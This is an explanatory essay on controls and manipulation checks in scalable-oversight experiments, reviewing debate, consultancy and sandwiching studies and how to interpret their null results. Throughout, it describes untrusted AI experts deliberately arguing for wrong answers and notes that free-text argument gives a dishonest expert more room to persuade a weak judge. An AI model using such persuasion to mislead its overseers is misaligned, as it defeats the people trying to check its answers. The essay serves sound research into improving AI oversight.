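# Positive controls and manipulation checks in AI oversight experiments

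## What can it mean when an oversight experiment finds no effect?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. Developers currently train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, and these ratings are of little use once raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct. Many of the proposed remedies are oversight protocols, set procedures in which a weaker judge uses stronger, untrusted experts to reach a correct answer. The judge, a person or a weaker model, gives the final answer. The experts are usually models, though in some studies they are people.

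An oversight experiment tests such a protocol on a small scale. Researchers choose questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, then compare accuracy under the protocol with accuracy when the judge works alone or has simpler help. Results so far are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of a strong model argue over claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after. Language model judges mostly showed no comparable gain, and some became less accurate.

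A null result, meaning no detectable difference between the protocol and its comparison, is hard to interpret. One possible explanation is that arguments from untrusted experts do not help a weaker judge. Another is that the experiment did not fairly test whether they do, because the judge could already answer the questions, the experts knew no more than the judge did, or the judge misunderstood the task. Accuracy can be the same in all of these cases, so researchers have to measure something else to tell them apart.

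### Sandwiching

The basic design goes back to Cotra's essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The language model GPT-3 had been trained on so much medical text that it could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but its default answers were closer to imitations of those strangers. Cotra asked how people who know less than a model about a subject could get its best answers, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

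Ajeya Cotra suggested "sandwiching" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at a given task and one more capable, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. People who cannot program might try to train a coding model to the standard of expert software engineers, and people who barely know French might try the same with a translation model. The more capable group's judgments are used to check the results. Once models outperform every human at a task, nobody will be able to provide that check, so the methods have to be tested on tasks where some people still can.

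*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experiment. Non-expert participants had to get good answers out of an unreliable model without any help from experts. The experiment relaxed the full design in two ways. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and published answers to multiple-choice tests replaced the live experts who would otherwise grade the results at the end. In one of the two tasks, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a short story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Alone, they got 48.6% right. The model alone got 59.2%, or 66.9% with more elaborate prompting. Participants who could chat with the model got 76.8%, and the published figure for readers with unlimited time was 93.5%.

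The judge's accuracy with no help, here 48.6%, is the floor. The ceiling is the accuracy a judge reaches with full access to the evidence or the correct answers, here 93.5%. The gap recovered is the share of the distance between them that the protocol covers:

gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) ≈ 0.63

The 63% is a little rough because the ceiling comes from a majority vote among three readers, while the other two figures are averages for individuals. A lone reader would probably do somewhat worse than the vote, which would lower the ceiling and raise the recovered share. Still, the fraction shows how much of the possible improvement was achieved, which the raw gain does not. A gain of ten points is most of the possible improvement if there were twelve points to gain, but less than a quarter of it if there were forty-five.

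Bowman and colleagues also had to exclude data to preserve their sandwiching design. In each group of five participants, one person scored far higher alone than the others did (89% against 49% on the stories, and 84% against 57% on the exam questions). The team left these people out of the results because they could already do what the model was supposed to help with. They acknowledged that this created a selection effect, which made it harder to observe cases where the model failed to help.

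### Debate and consultancy

Chatting with one assistant is one of the simplest protocols. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had earlier proposed a more adversarial one, a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

In their example, a person is choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point at which one side runs out of replies, rather than everything that bears on the choice.

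Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting, and a null result in a debate experiment is interesting mainly as possible evidence about the claim. In their small test, two agents debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and a program that could see only a few of its pixels judged the debate. When the program saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

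In most later debate experiments, each question comes with a right and a wrong answer, and the experimenter assigns one to each debater. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a looser form of debate, in which one expert proposes its own answer and a second expert, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it.

The usual comparison condition is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judge questions a single expert, who in most studies has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended it as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model can earn approval for being convincing whether or not it is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also compares consultancy to ordinary use, where a person has to decide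 whether to accept one model's answer.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task it tested, but cautioned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because a coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right answer. A null result therefore means different things depending on the baseline. If debate only ties with a judge working alone, the experts added nothing measurable. If it ties with an "open" consultant, who defends the answer it arrived at, the second expert added nothing measurable to the first, though the first may still have helped a good deal. Elasky and colleagues prefer the open consultant as a baseline because it lacks a critic but isn't forced to defend a falsehood.

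### Two ways of making the experts stronger

These experiments don't test anything unless the experts have information or abilities that the judge lacks. Experimenters can let only the experts read a document, or they can give both the same information and use a more capable model for the experts than for the judge.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks. On three of them, the experts could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. On the others, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge and experts saw the same material, so any gap between them was in skill. Debate beat the unaided judge on the tasks with a hidden article, but its advantage on the others was small or absent.

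Hiding a document is convenient because it makes the gap nearly certain, but it is artificial. The gap between people and far more capable AI systems will presumably extend to reasoning and creativity, as Kenton and colleagues argue. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) concede in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that access to information is only one way for a model to be stronger than its supervisor. Using a more capable model is closer to the real problem, but it leaves the size of the gap uncertain. Carro and colleagues inferred the size from public benchmark leaderboards, which they describe as a limited measure. The quantity that matters is the expert advantage, the margin by which the experts beat the judge on the same questions.

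### The story the judge cannot read

The most used test bed is *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of reading-comprehension questions originally built to test how well language models handle long texts. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Most of the questions are about stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, and most of those stories are science fiction. One of the easier questions asks what a character named Russell fears most. The options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone (the correct answer), and living forever.

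Pang and colleagues wanted questions that a reader could not answer by skimming, so five annotators tried each question with 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more to choose an answer. If most of them got it wrong but readers without a time limit agreed on the answer, the question went into a "hard" subset, which has 3,360 questions. Readers with unlimited time scored 93.5% on a sample of the whole set and 89.1% on the hard questions in that sample.

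Michael and colleagues took hard questions about the Gutenberg stories and kept two options for each, the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had most often picked as the best distractor. The debaters read the story, but the judge saw only what they quoted. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation that the interface highlighted as genuine, so a full round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge gave a probability for each answer as the debate went on and received a small scoring penalty for every extra round. Without the penalty, the debaters could in principle have continued until they had quoted the entire story, leaving no information gap between them and the judge. Outside knowledge helped little because the stories are fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge's opening probability was between 45%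 and 55%.

Khan and colleagues applied the design to language models, with three rounds, a 900-word transcript limit, and a tool that marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text. They added a "naive" judge that saw only the question and the two answers, as a floor for accuracy, and an "expert" judge that read the whole story, as a ceiling.

Results on QuALITY are mixed. Two early experiments by Parrish and colleagues found no gain from debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) says these experiments gave judges a short time with the story instead of hiding it. Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when people did the arguing but not when GPT-4 did. They suspected either that GPT-4 argued too poorly or that their prompt had not brought out its ability. Where debate does help, its advantage shrinks when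 the judge can also read the passage. Elasky and colleagues take this to mean that some of the gain comes from debaters finding the right evidence, a more modest benefit than helping a judge check an argument.

### Controls and checks

The standard solution to this problem in other sciences is a positive control, a condition known in advance to work, which shows that the experiment can detect an effect. For example, *Method development and clinical validation of LAMP-CRISPR/Cas12a for rapid detection* describes a test for respiratory infections in children in which a sample that contains the pathogen gives off a rising fluorescent signal. The laboratory tests a known positive alongside the patients' samples. If the known positive stays dark, a dark patient sample doesn't show that the pathogen is absent, and the laboratory has to extract and test again.

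When a new drug does no better than placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have shown that it does. An international guideline quoted by EFSPI (2024), a European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Ng recommends adding an established drug as a third arm. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the problem is more likely to be the new drug than the trial. Researchers routinely consider alternative explanations and run controls when they get a positive finding, but they are often less careful with negative findings. *Beyond the null* urges them to treat negative findings with the same care.

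A manipulation check measures whether an experiment produced the intended state. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes a classic example from psychology, Stanley Schachter's study of whether anxious people seek company. A stern experimenter in a white lab coat told participants they would receive a series of electric shocks. Participants then filled in an anxiety scale before reporting whether they would rather wait alone or with others. In some follow-up studies, the threat did not raise anxiety significantly. Without the scale, a null result in those studies would have looked like evidence about anxious people, even though few of the participants may have been anxious.

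A comprehension check tests whether participants understood the instructions or the material. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, a replication of a psychology study, participants read a scenario about an animal and later had to identify whether it went to another paddock, went free in a forest, or became meat. Nine people failed at least one such question. The paper classes the question as a manipulation check, as many papers do, but a participant can know that the animal became meat without feeling anything the experimenters hoped to induce.

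An oversight experiment can go wrong in a handful of places, and these four questions cover most of them:

1. Did the judge have room to improve? The floor has to sit well below the ceiling on the questions actually asked. The ceiling doubles as a positive control, because a judge who gains nothing from the full evidence is unlikely to gain from a debate about it.
2. Do the experts know more than the judge? Measuring the expert advantage is a manipulation check.
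3. Does the honest side win when it holds the truth? Experimenters can give the honest expert an oracle, a source of guaranteed truth such as the correct answer, the decisive evidence or verified facts, and see whether the judge then comes down on the right side. This is a positive control for the arguing and the judging together.
4. Do the judges understand the rules and follow them? A comprehension check covers the understanding. Whether judges then do as instructed takes a look at their behaviour.

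### What a null is worth

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much such checks can matter. Suppose that before the experiment, a researcher thinks a protocol has a 50% chance of working. If the protocol works and the setup is sound, the experiment still misses the effect 20% of the time. If the protocol doesn't work or the setup is broken, the experiment finds no effect 95% of the time.

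Now suppose no one has checked the setup and it has even odds of being sound. If the idea works, the chance of a null is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.575. If the idea is wrong, the chance is 0.95. By Bayes' rule, belief in the idea after a null is

0.5 × 0.575 / (0.5 × 0.575 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.38

Check results change the probability that the setup is sound. Suppose passing the checks raises that probability to 95% and failing one lowers it to 10%.

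| State of the setup | Chance that it is sound | Chance of a null if the idea works | Belief in the idea after a null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 50% | 57.5% | 38% |
| Passed its checks | 95% | 23.75% | 20% |
| Failed a check | 10% | 87.5% | 48% |

A null result from the setup that failed barely moves the researcher's belief, from 50% to 48%. The same result from the setup that passed cuts it by more than half. A sceptic who started at 20% would end at about 13%, 6% and 19% in the three rows, so the pattern does not depend on starting from even odds.

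Ordinarily the setup is unchecked, and there are four equally likely possibilities before the experiment: the idea works or does not, and the setup is sound or is not. A null result lowers the probability that the idea works and the setup is sound from 25% to about 7%, and raises each of the other three to about 31%. The researcher learns that the idea, the setup or both probably failed, but very little about which.

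Repeating the experiment doesn't solve this problem either if the same flaw carries over from one run to the next. A second null from the same unchecked design lowers belief in the effect only from 38% to 34%, and no number of further nulls can bring it below one third, because a broken setup would produce a null every time. On these numbers, a single null from a setup that has passed its checks lowers belief to 20%, which is further than any number of nulls from an unchecked setup could.

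## Did the judge have room to improve, and could any help have improved it?

The floor and the ceiling show whether a judge had room to improve, and a null result means little unless the experimenters know both. A third measurement is a positive control, in which judges get help that the experimenters already have good reason to think works. It shows whether the experiment could have detected an improvement under its own conditions.

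### What each measurement rules out

The floor, meaning the judge's accuracy without help, shows whether the judge had room to improve. Khan and colleagues ran into a high floor before their main experiment. They had copies of GPT-4 debate questions from ten standard benchmarks, with another copy as the judge, and on all but one benchmark debate did worse than asking the model directly. The judge alone already scored above 70% on every dataset. Suspecting that this was the problem, they moved to GPQA, a set of science questions written by specialists, on which GPT-4 got fewer than 40% right. Debate didn't help there either, apparently because the debaters no longer knew enough to build a persuasive argument. A low floor is therefore necessary for a fair test, but it doesn't guarantee that the experts can help.

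A floor can also show that the judge already knows the answers from somewhere else. Michael and colleagues think it likely that GPT-4 saw the public-domain *QuALITY* stories in training, so a model may have read a story even when the experiment hides it. Khan and colleagues' naive judge, which saw only the question and two answers, scored 48%, about chance, so there was no sign that it remembered the stories. A quotation in a debate could still remind the judge of a story, and a naive judge can't detect that because it sees no quotations.

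A high ceiling shows that the questions have clear answers and that judges can use the evidence when they have it. Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling for their experiment by asking the debaters, who had read the stories, whether the official answers were correct. The debaters called 10% of the answers completely arguable and thought another 3% were probably or definitely wrong. Counting each arguable answer as half right gave a ceiling of about 92.5%. Khan and colleagues also report a ceiling of 92.5%, but theirs is a model's measured score, and the match is a coincidence. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment started close to 50% accuracy and reached 84% with debates between people, which closed about 80% of the gap to the ceiling.

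These numbers also help interpret the same study's null result for GPT-4 experts, where judges scored 78% after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. Both scores are at least 12 points below the estimated ceiling, so debate had room to beat consultancy, and the difficulty of the questions can't explain why it didn't.

Some designs have no obvious ceiling on the judge's performance. Six of the nine tasks used by Kenton and colleagues had no hidden article to give the judge, so a small advantage for debate on those tasks could be most of the possible improvement or hardly any of it.

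A known-helpful aid tests whether judges can improve under the experiment's own conditions. It reaches them in the same interface and under the same time limit as the debate, whereas a ceiling usually comes from more generous conditions, such as the full text and unlimited time. If the aid doesn't raise accuracy, there is little reason to expect that anything else would have.

| Measurement | What the judge gets | Explanation of a null that it can rule out | Explanation that it leaves open |
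|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Only the question and the possible answers | The judge already knew the answers | No help could have improved this judge |
| Ceiling | All the evidence | The questions have no clear answer, or the judge cannot use the evidence | The judge could not use help under the experiment's own conditions |
| Known-helpful aid | Help that works, under the experiment's own conditions | The experiment cannot detect any help | The judge can use this kind of help but not the kind under test |

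### The gap that debate closed for model judges

Khan and colleagues measured both ends for their model judges. Against the naive judge's 48%, a judge who read a debate scored 75.6% and the expert judge scored 92.5%. The gap recovered is

gap recovered = (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 ≈ 0.62

Their own calculation, on a set of 400 questions, gave 60%. Consultancy brought judges to only 54%, which is about 13% of the gap.

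Even with the full story, the model got about one question in thirteen wrong, so measuring against 100% instead of this ceiling would have counted those errors against debate. Dividing by the gap also makes comparisons between judges of different abilities fairer, since a weaker model makes more mistakes even with the full text. On this measure, debate recovered more of the gap as the judge became more capable, and consultancy recovered less. A strong judge seems to benefit more from two experts who disagree than from one who may be lying.

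### Why the human figures give only an upper bound

Human judges did better than models in the same study, scoring 60% without a transcript and 88% after reading a debate. No human judge read the stories, so Khan and colleagues did not measure a ceiling themselves. They used the 89% that Pang and colleagues had reported for unhurried readers on the hard questions. Khan and colleagues expected readers to do at least that well on the questions in their study, because they had kept only those that every unhurried reader answered correctly.

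If the ceiling is 89%, debate recovered 28 of a possible 29 points, or 97%. A higher ceiling lowers that share. It is 86% at Michael and colleagues' estimate of 92.5%, which also comes from filtered *QuALITY* questions, and 70% at a ceiling of 100%. The data are therefore compatible with debate being nearly as good as reading the story, and also with debate missing almost a third of the possible improvement.

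The floor is also uncertain, because the 60% comes from a separate experiment on 24 questions, while the debate result comes from 47 different ones. Raising the floor from 50% to 70% barely changes the upper bound, which falls from 97% to 95%. The lower bound, which assumes a ceiling of 100%, falls much more, from 76% to 60%.

Even the ceiling of at least 89% is expected rather than measured. Pang and colleagues' figure again comes from a majority vote, which a single reader would probably not match. But their readers chose among four answers, while Khan and colleagues' judges had the easier task of choosing between two.

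A direct measurement would have added little time to the study. Each of the 47 questions came from a different story, and a story takes at most about half an hour to read, so reading each one once would have taken around 24 hours. The judges spent more than a thousand hours on the whole study.

### Ninety seconds with the story

The two early nulls on *QuALITY* are more complicated because judges could see the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, they kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and collected an argument for each. An argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets of up to 250 characters from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose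 their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers because they are harder to argue for. The released dataset contains 2,944 arguments about 112 stories.

The judges were 194 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a reading test and faced occasional attention checks. They could read the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a timer, which gave them 90 seconds with the whole story on screen. The story then disappeared, and they had 30 more seconds to answer. Three people judged each question, and nobody saw the same question twice.

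Some judges saw only the passage, some also saw the snippets for both answers, and some saw the snippets and the arguments as well. Parrish and colleagues break down accuracy by which earlier readers had chosen the wrong answer or named it as the most tempting one.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Passage alone | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
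| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both (about half the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding arguments to the snippets lowered it by 2 to 5 points. The three conditions rank in the same order in every row, but the drop from adding arguments could be noise. Parrish and colleagues report no significance test for the comparison and conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

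The passage-only condition shows how judges performed without help from the writers, though it isn't a strict floor because judges could search the story for the answer. The study had no ceiling condition, but unhurried readers in Pang and colleagues' sample scored between 89% and 93.5%, depending on the questions, so judges at 68% had more than 20 points to gain. Snippets recovered roughly a fifth to a quarter of that. The null result for arguments therefore didn't come from a lack of room to improve or from an experiment in which nothing could help.

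### What the snippets prove

The snippets show that judges could use evidence. This is a useful thing to know, but the null is about arguments.

For a judge with 90 seconds and 5,000 words, the main difficulty is finding the right paragraph. A snippet solves this almost by itself, and in this interface clicking on one scrolled the story to its source. To gain from an argument, a judge has to follow a claim, compare it with a competing claim and work out which writer is being misleading. A judge can be good at finding the right paragraph and still have no time to weigh the arguments. The study lacked a matching control, which would have given judges arguments already known to help.

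Many judges seem to have made little use of the arguments. The median judge finished in 54 seconds with snippets alone and in 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. Two full-length arguments total about 170 words, which take about 40 seconds to read, so the three extra seconds suggest that judges skimmed them, skipped them or took time from the story to read them. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after finding them misleading, and the rest gave unclear answers.

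Parrish and colleagues tested whether judges were short of time by trying limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot. The limits made almost no difference, and they concluded that reading time didn't explain the result for arguments. Judges who reported reading the arguments were also no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them, which is some evidence that the arguments didn't help even people who read them. That evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because judges chose whether to read and most answered before the timer ran out. Judges earned money per task, so a longer limit gave them little reason to slow down.

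Parrish and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the two writers worked independently and did not rebut each other's arguments.

Khan and colleagues later found a similar pattern with model judges. They compared debates in which the experts could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judges were much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. They argue that free text gives the dishonest expert more room to persuade.

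This makes the two studies look less contradictory than their titles suggest. Whether a result counts as null depends heavily on whether the evidence belongs to the protocol or to the baseline. Khan and colleagues' headline result compares judges given both quotations and arguments with judges given no help, and debate does better. If they had used quotations alone as the baseline, they would have reported that arguments do harm. Parrish and colleagues used snippets as the baseline and reported that arguments don't help. If they had used the passage alone, they would have reported a gain of 1 to 5 points.

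### The second round

A follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested whether the missing replies were the problem. It reused the earlier questions and arguments, and ten hired writers added counter-arguments, each attacking one of the original arguments. The judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32. They had five minutes per judgment with the story on screen, and judged each question twice, after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments.

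Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with the middle position for abstaining. Under the first pay scheme, it was worth abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure. Parrish and colleagues then raised that threshold to 75%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

| Pay scheme and stage | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
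|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, opening arguments | 74.8 / 17.1 / 8.0 | 72.8 / 20.4 / 6.8 |
| 60% threshold, counter-arguments | 74.8 / 17.5 / 7.7 | 72.2 / 20.7 / 7.1 |
| 75% threshold, opening arguments | 63.3 / 13.7 / 23.0 | 60.6 / 13.3 / 26.1 |
| 75% threshold, counter-arguments | 66.7 / 13.7 / 19.6 | 64.7 / 13.3 / 22.0 |

Arguments made no significant difference to accuracy in any version. Under the first scheme, judges who saw the opening arguments were right on 78% of the questions they answered, compared with 81% for judges who did not see them. Under the stricter scheme, both groups were right on 82%.

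To check the arguments in this study, members of the research team read four randomly chosen stories and rated every argument and counter-argument about them from 1 to 10. Average ratings ranged from 7.1 to 7.9 and were slightly higher for the correct side. The team judged that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for wrong answers, clearly responded to the argument they were supposed to attack. Poorly written arguments are therefore an unlikely explanation for the null result.

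But the raters, who had read the whole story, scored each argument by whether they could think of a better one for the same answer, not by how useful it was to a judge. An excellent argument for a false answer would get a high score, even though it could mislead the judge. The ratings show that the writers made good use of what they had, but not that someone with five minutes and no knowledge of the story could tell the honest writer from the dishonest one.

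The raters also noticed that some questions had one plainly false answer, while others asked for interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible to some degree. Even a perfect debate can't help much with interpretive questions, and without a ceiling measured on these questions, we can't tell how many points the judge could have gained.

The most serious gap is the lack of a passage-only condition. Parrish and colleagues left it out because the single-turn study had already shown that snippets help. But that study gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds, while this one gave 16 selected freelancers five minutes, and a good reader can find a lot in five minutes without snippets. If snippets help by saving search time, they will help less when judges have more time. The single-turn pilot is consistent with this, since the small gains from longer time limits were largest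 for judges who had only the passage.

If the selected freelancers would have scored about 75% with the passage alone, the snippets did not help them, and the study gives no evidence that any help could have improved their answers in the time they had. If they would have scored 65%, the snippets still helped, and the null result for arguments is about as informative as it was in the single-turn study. A third condition with only the passage would have shown which was true, but it would have required about 50% more judgments. Without it, the snippet condition can serve only as a baseline, not as a positive control.

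### How later papers cite the two studies

In the single-turn paper, Parrish and colleagues wrote that the study was "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness of such a set-up" and that the negative result might be specific to their task. They were firmer in the two-turn paper, although its controls were weaker. There they concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions, and that it may do harm when judges have little incentive to abstain. They left open that it could help elsewhere, for example on highly technical tasks.

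Later papers mostly cite the result without mentioning the controls. Kenton and colleagues correctly write that the two experiments "failed to significantly improve judge accuracy", but their one-sentence summary leaves out the snippets and the fact that judges could see the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* likewise reports that debate did not help judges in practice, though it also includes Michael and colleagues' explanation of why their own result was different.

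That explanation has three parts. Michael and colleagues let judges extend a debate for as long as they wanted, so a debater could always expect another round in which a lie might come out. Judges could also question the debaters, and they couldn't see the story. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges who can skim the story may learn more from skimming than from the arguments, and so give the arguments little attention.

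All three are plausible, but Michael and colleagues changed them together and also used mostly competitive debaters instead of freelance writers, so their success can't show which change mattered. They compared debate with consultancy but not with quotations alone, so they didn't test whether arguments add anything to well-chosen evidence. Both Parrish studies tested this and found no benefit.

One of their measurements does suggest that the second expert contributes more than extra text. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than pairs of human debaters (402 characters against 362), yet judges were right 74% of the time with a consultant and 84% with a debate. An opponent may help mainly by quoting passages that the other expert would rather leave out. If so, a judge who already has snippets from both sides, as every judge with snippets did in the Parrish studies, already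 has most of the benefit.

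## Do the debaters know more than the judge?

Even if a judge has room to improve, experts who make the same mistakes as the judge won't correct them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state a version of this as a theorem in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Suppose that hearing two experts never makes a judge less accurate, whatever procedure they follow, and makes the judge more accurate under at least one procedure. Then at least one expert must be more capable than the judge, where capability determines how accurate each is when working alone.

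The theorem concerns a guaranteed benefit, but experts who are no better than the judge can still help if they make different mistakes. If the judge and an expert each misjudge 20 of 100 answers, with five in common, a judge who could always tell which of them was right would misjudge only those five. A judge who always took the expert's word would still misjudge 20. The size of the expert advantage therefore matters most for judges who tend to defer.

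### Ranking, solving and classifying

The easiest way to estimate the expert advantage is to look up both models on a public leaderboard, as Carro and colleagues did. But a leaderboard averages over a different set of questions, so a model that ranks higher overall may have no advantage on the questions in the experiment.

Researchers can instead have both models solve the experiment's own questions. This is more direct, but the judge usually has to decide whether someone else's answer is right, which can be much easier or only slightly easier than solving the question. The closest match to the judge's job is therefore a classification test, in which each model labels proposed answers correct or incorrect.

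A model that solves more problems than another can still be worse at classifying answers as right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues tested models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and produce the exact output grid. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles, and Opus 4.5 solved 28.8%. When each judged answers from a stronger model in its own family, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 76% of them correctly and Opus 4.5 labelled 63% correctly. The comparison is loose because the two judges saw different answers.

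### Five pairings

Elasky and colleagues paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and on 976 competitive-programming problems graded by hidden tests. The proposer gives a solution, the critic agrees or disagrees with it, both make two rounds of speeches, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic. In both conditions the judge sees the whole problem and answer, so the critic's only possible advantage over the judge is skill.

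Between 60% and 74% of the proposers' solutions were correct, so a judge could score fairly well on accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which penalises this. For each class of answer (correct and incorrect),

F1 = 2 × answers of that class labelled rightly / (2 × answers of that class labelled rightly + all wrong labels)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves all 100, accuracy is 70%. F1 is 140 / 170 ≈ 0.82 for the correct answers and 0 for the incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is only 0.41. The table gives each model's solving rate and the change in the judge's macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, on a 100-point scale.

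| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

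The debater solves more than the judge in every row, but debate helped in only three. Elasky and colleagues treat the 7.3-point gain in the first row, measured with a simpler judge prompt, as the safer estimate. For the two null results, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.3 points for gpt-oss and 4.6 points for Qwen3-4B, so any benefit is probably small.

The solving gap does not explain why debate helped in some pairings and not in others. Among the coding pairings, debate had no effect in the one with the largest gap (13 points, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B) and added 14 points in the one with the smallest (8.5 points). An experimenter who checked only that the debaters solve more problems than the judge would have passed all five pairings.

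Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The share of verdicts that wrongly approved a solution fell by 7 to 10 points compared with consultancy, while the share that wrongly rejected one changed by less than 3. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not help in the two coding pairings where Elasky and colleagues tried it. Judges did about as well as with one consultant in the larger pairing and 5.6 points worse in the smaller.

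### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to classify the proposer's answers better than the judge does from the answers alone, and the judge to check the critic's claims rather than summarise them as testimony.

The next table shows both parts. The macro-F1 scores are calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues published, and the last two columns show how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had done its own checking.

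| Judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1 from the answer alone | Critic's advantage | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86 | 66 | +20 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 74 | +16 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.5 | 74 | 62 | +12 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74 | 73 | +1 | 61–67% | 25–53% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 73 | 79 | −6 | 67–82% | 16–31% |

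The first three judges gained from debate and the last two did not. All five debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this more obvious measure does not separate the two groups.

In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only sums below n. Qwen3.5-35B, judging alone, re-ran the sample inputs from the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out again, built a test case that neither debater had used, and rejected the program.

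The other problem asks how many points someone must block to stop a piece from reaching a given distance, n. When n is zero, the program prints 4, but the right answer is 1. The critic identified this case but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss-20B judge then wrote a table in which the program handled zero correctly through a special case that doesn't exist in the code, and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

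### A rule fitted to five cases

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they found this condition by looking at the same five pairings it explains. They call it a hypothesis that their own experiments support, "not a law established at scale". *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training models with AI feedback, omits this caveat. It summarises the finding as debate helping only when the critic classifies better than the judge, and leaves out both the number of pairings and the part about checking.

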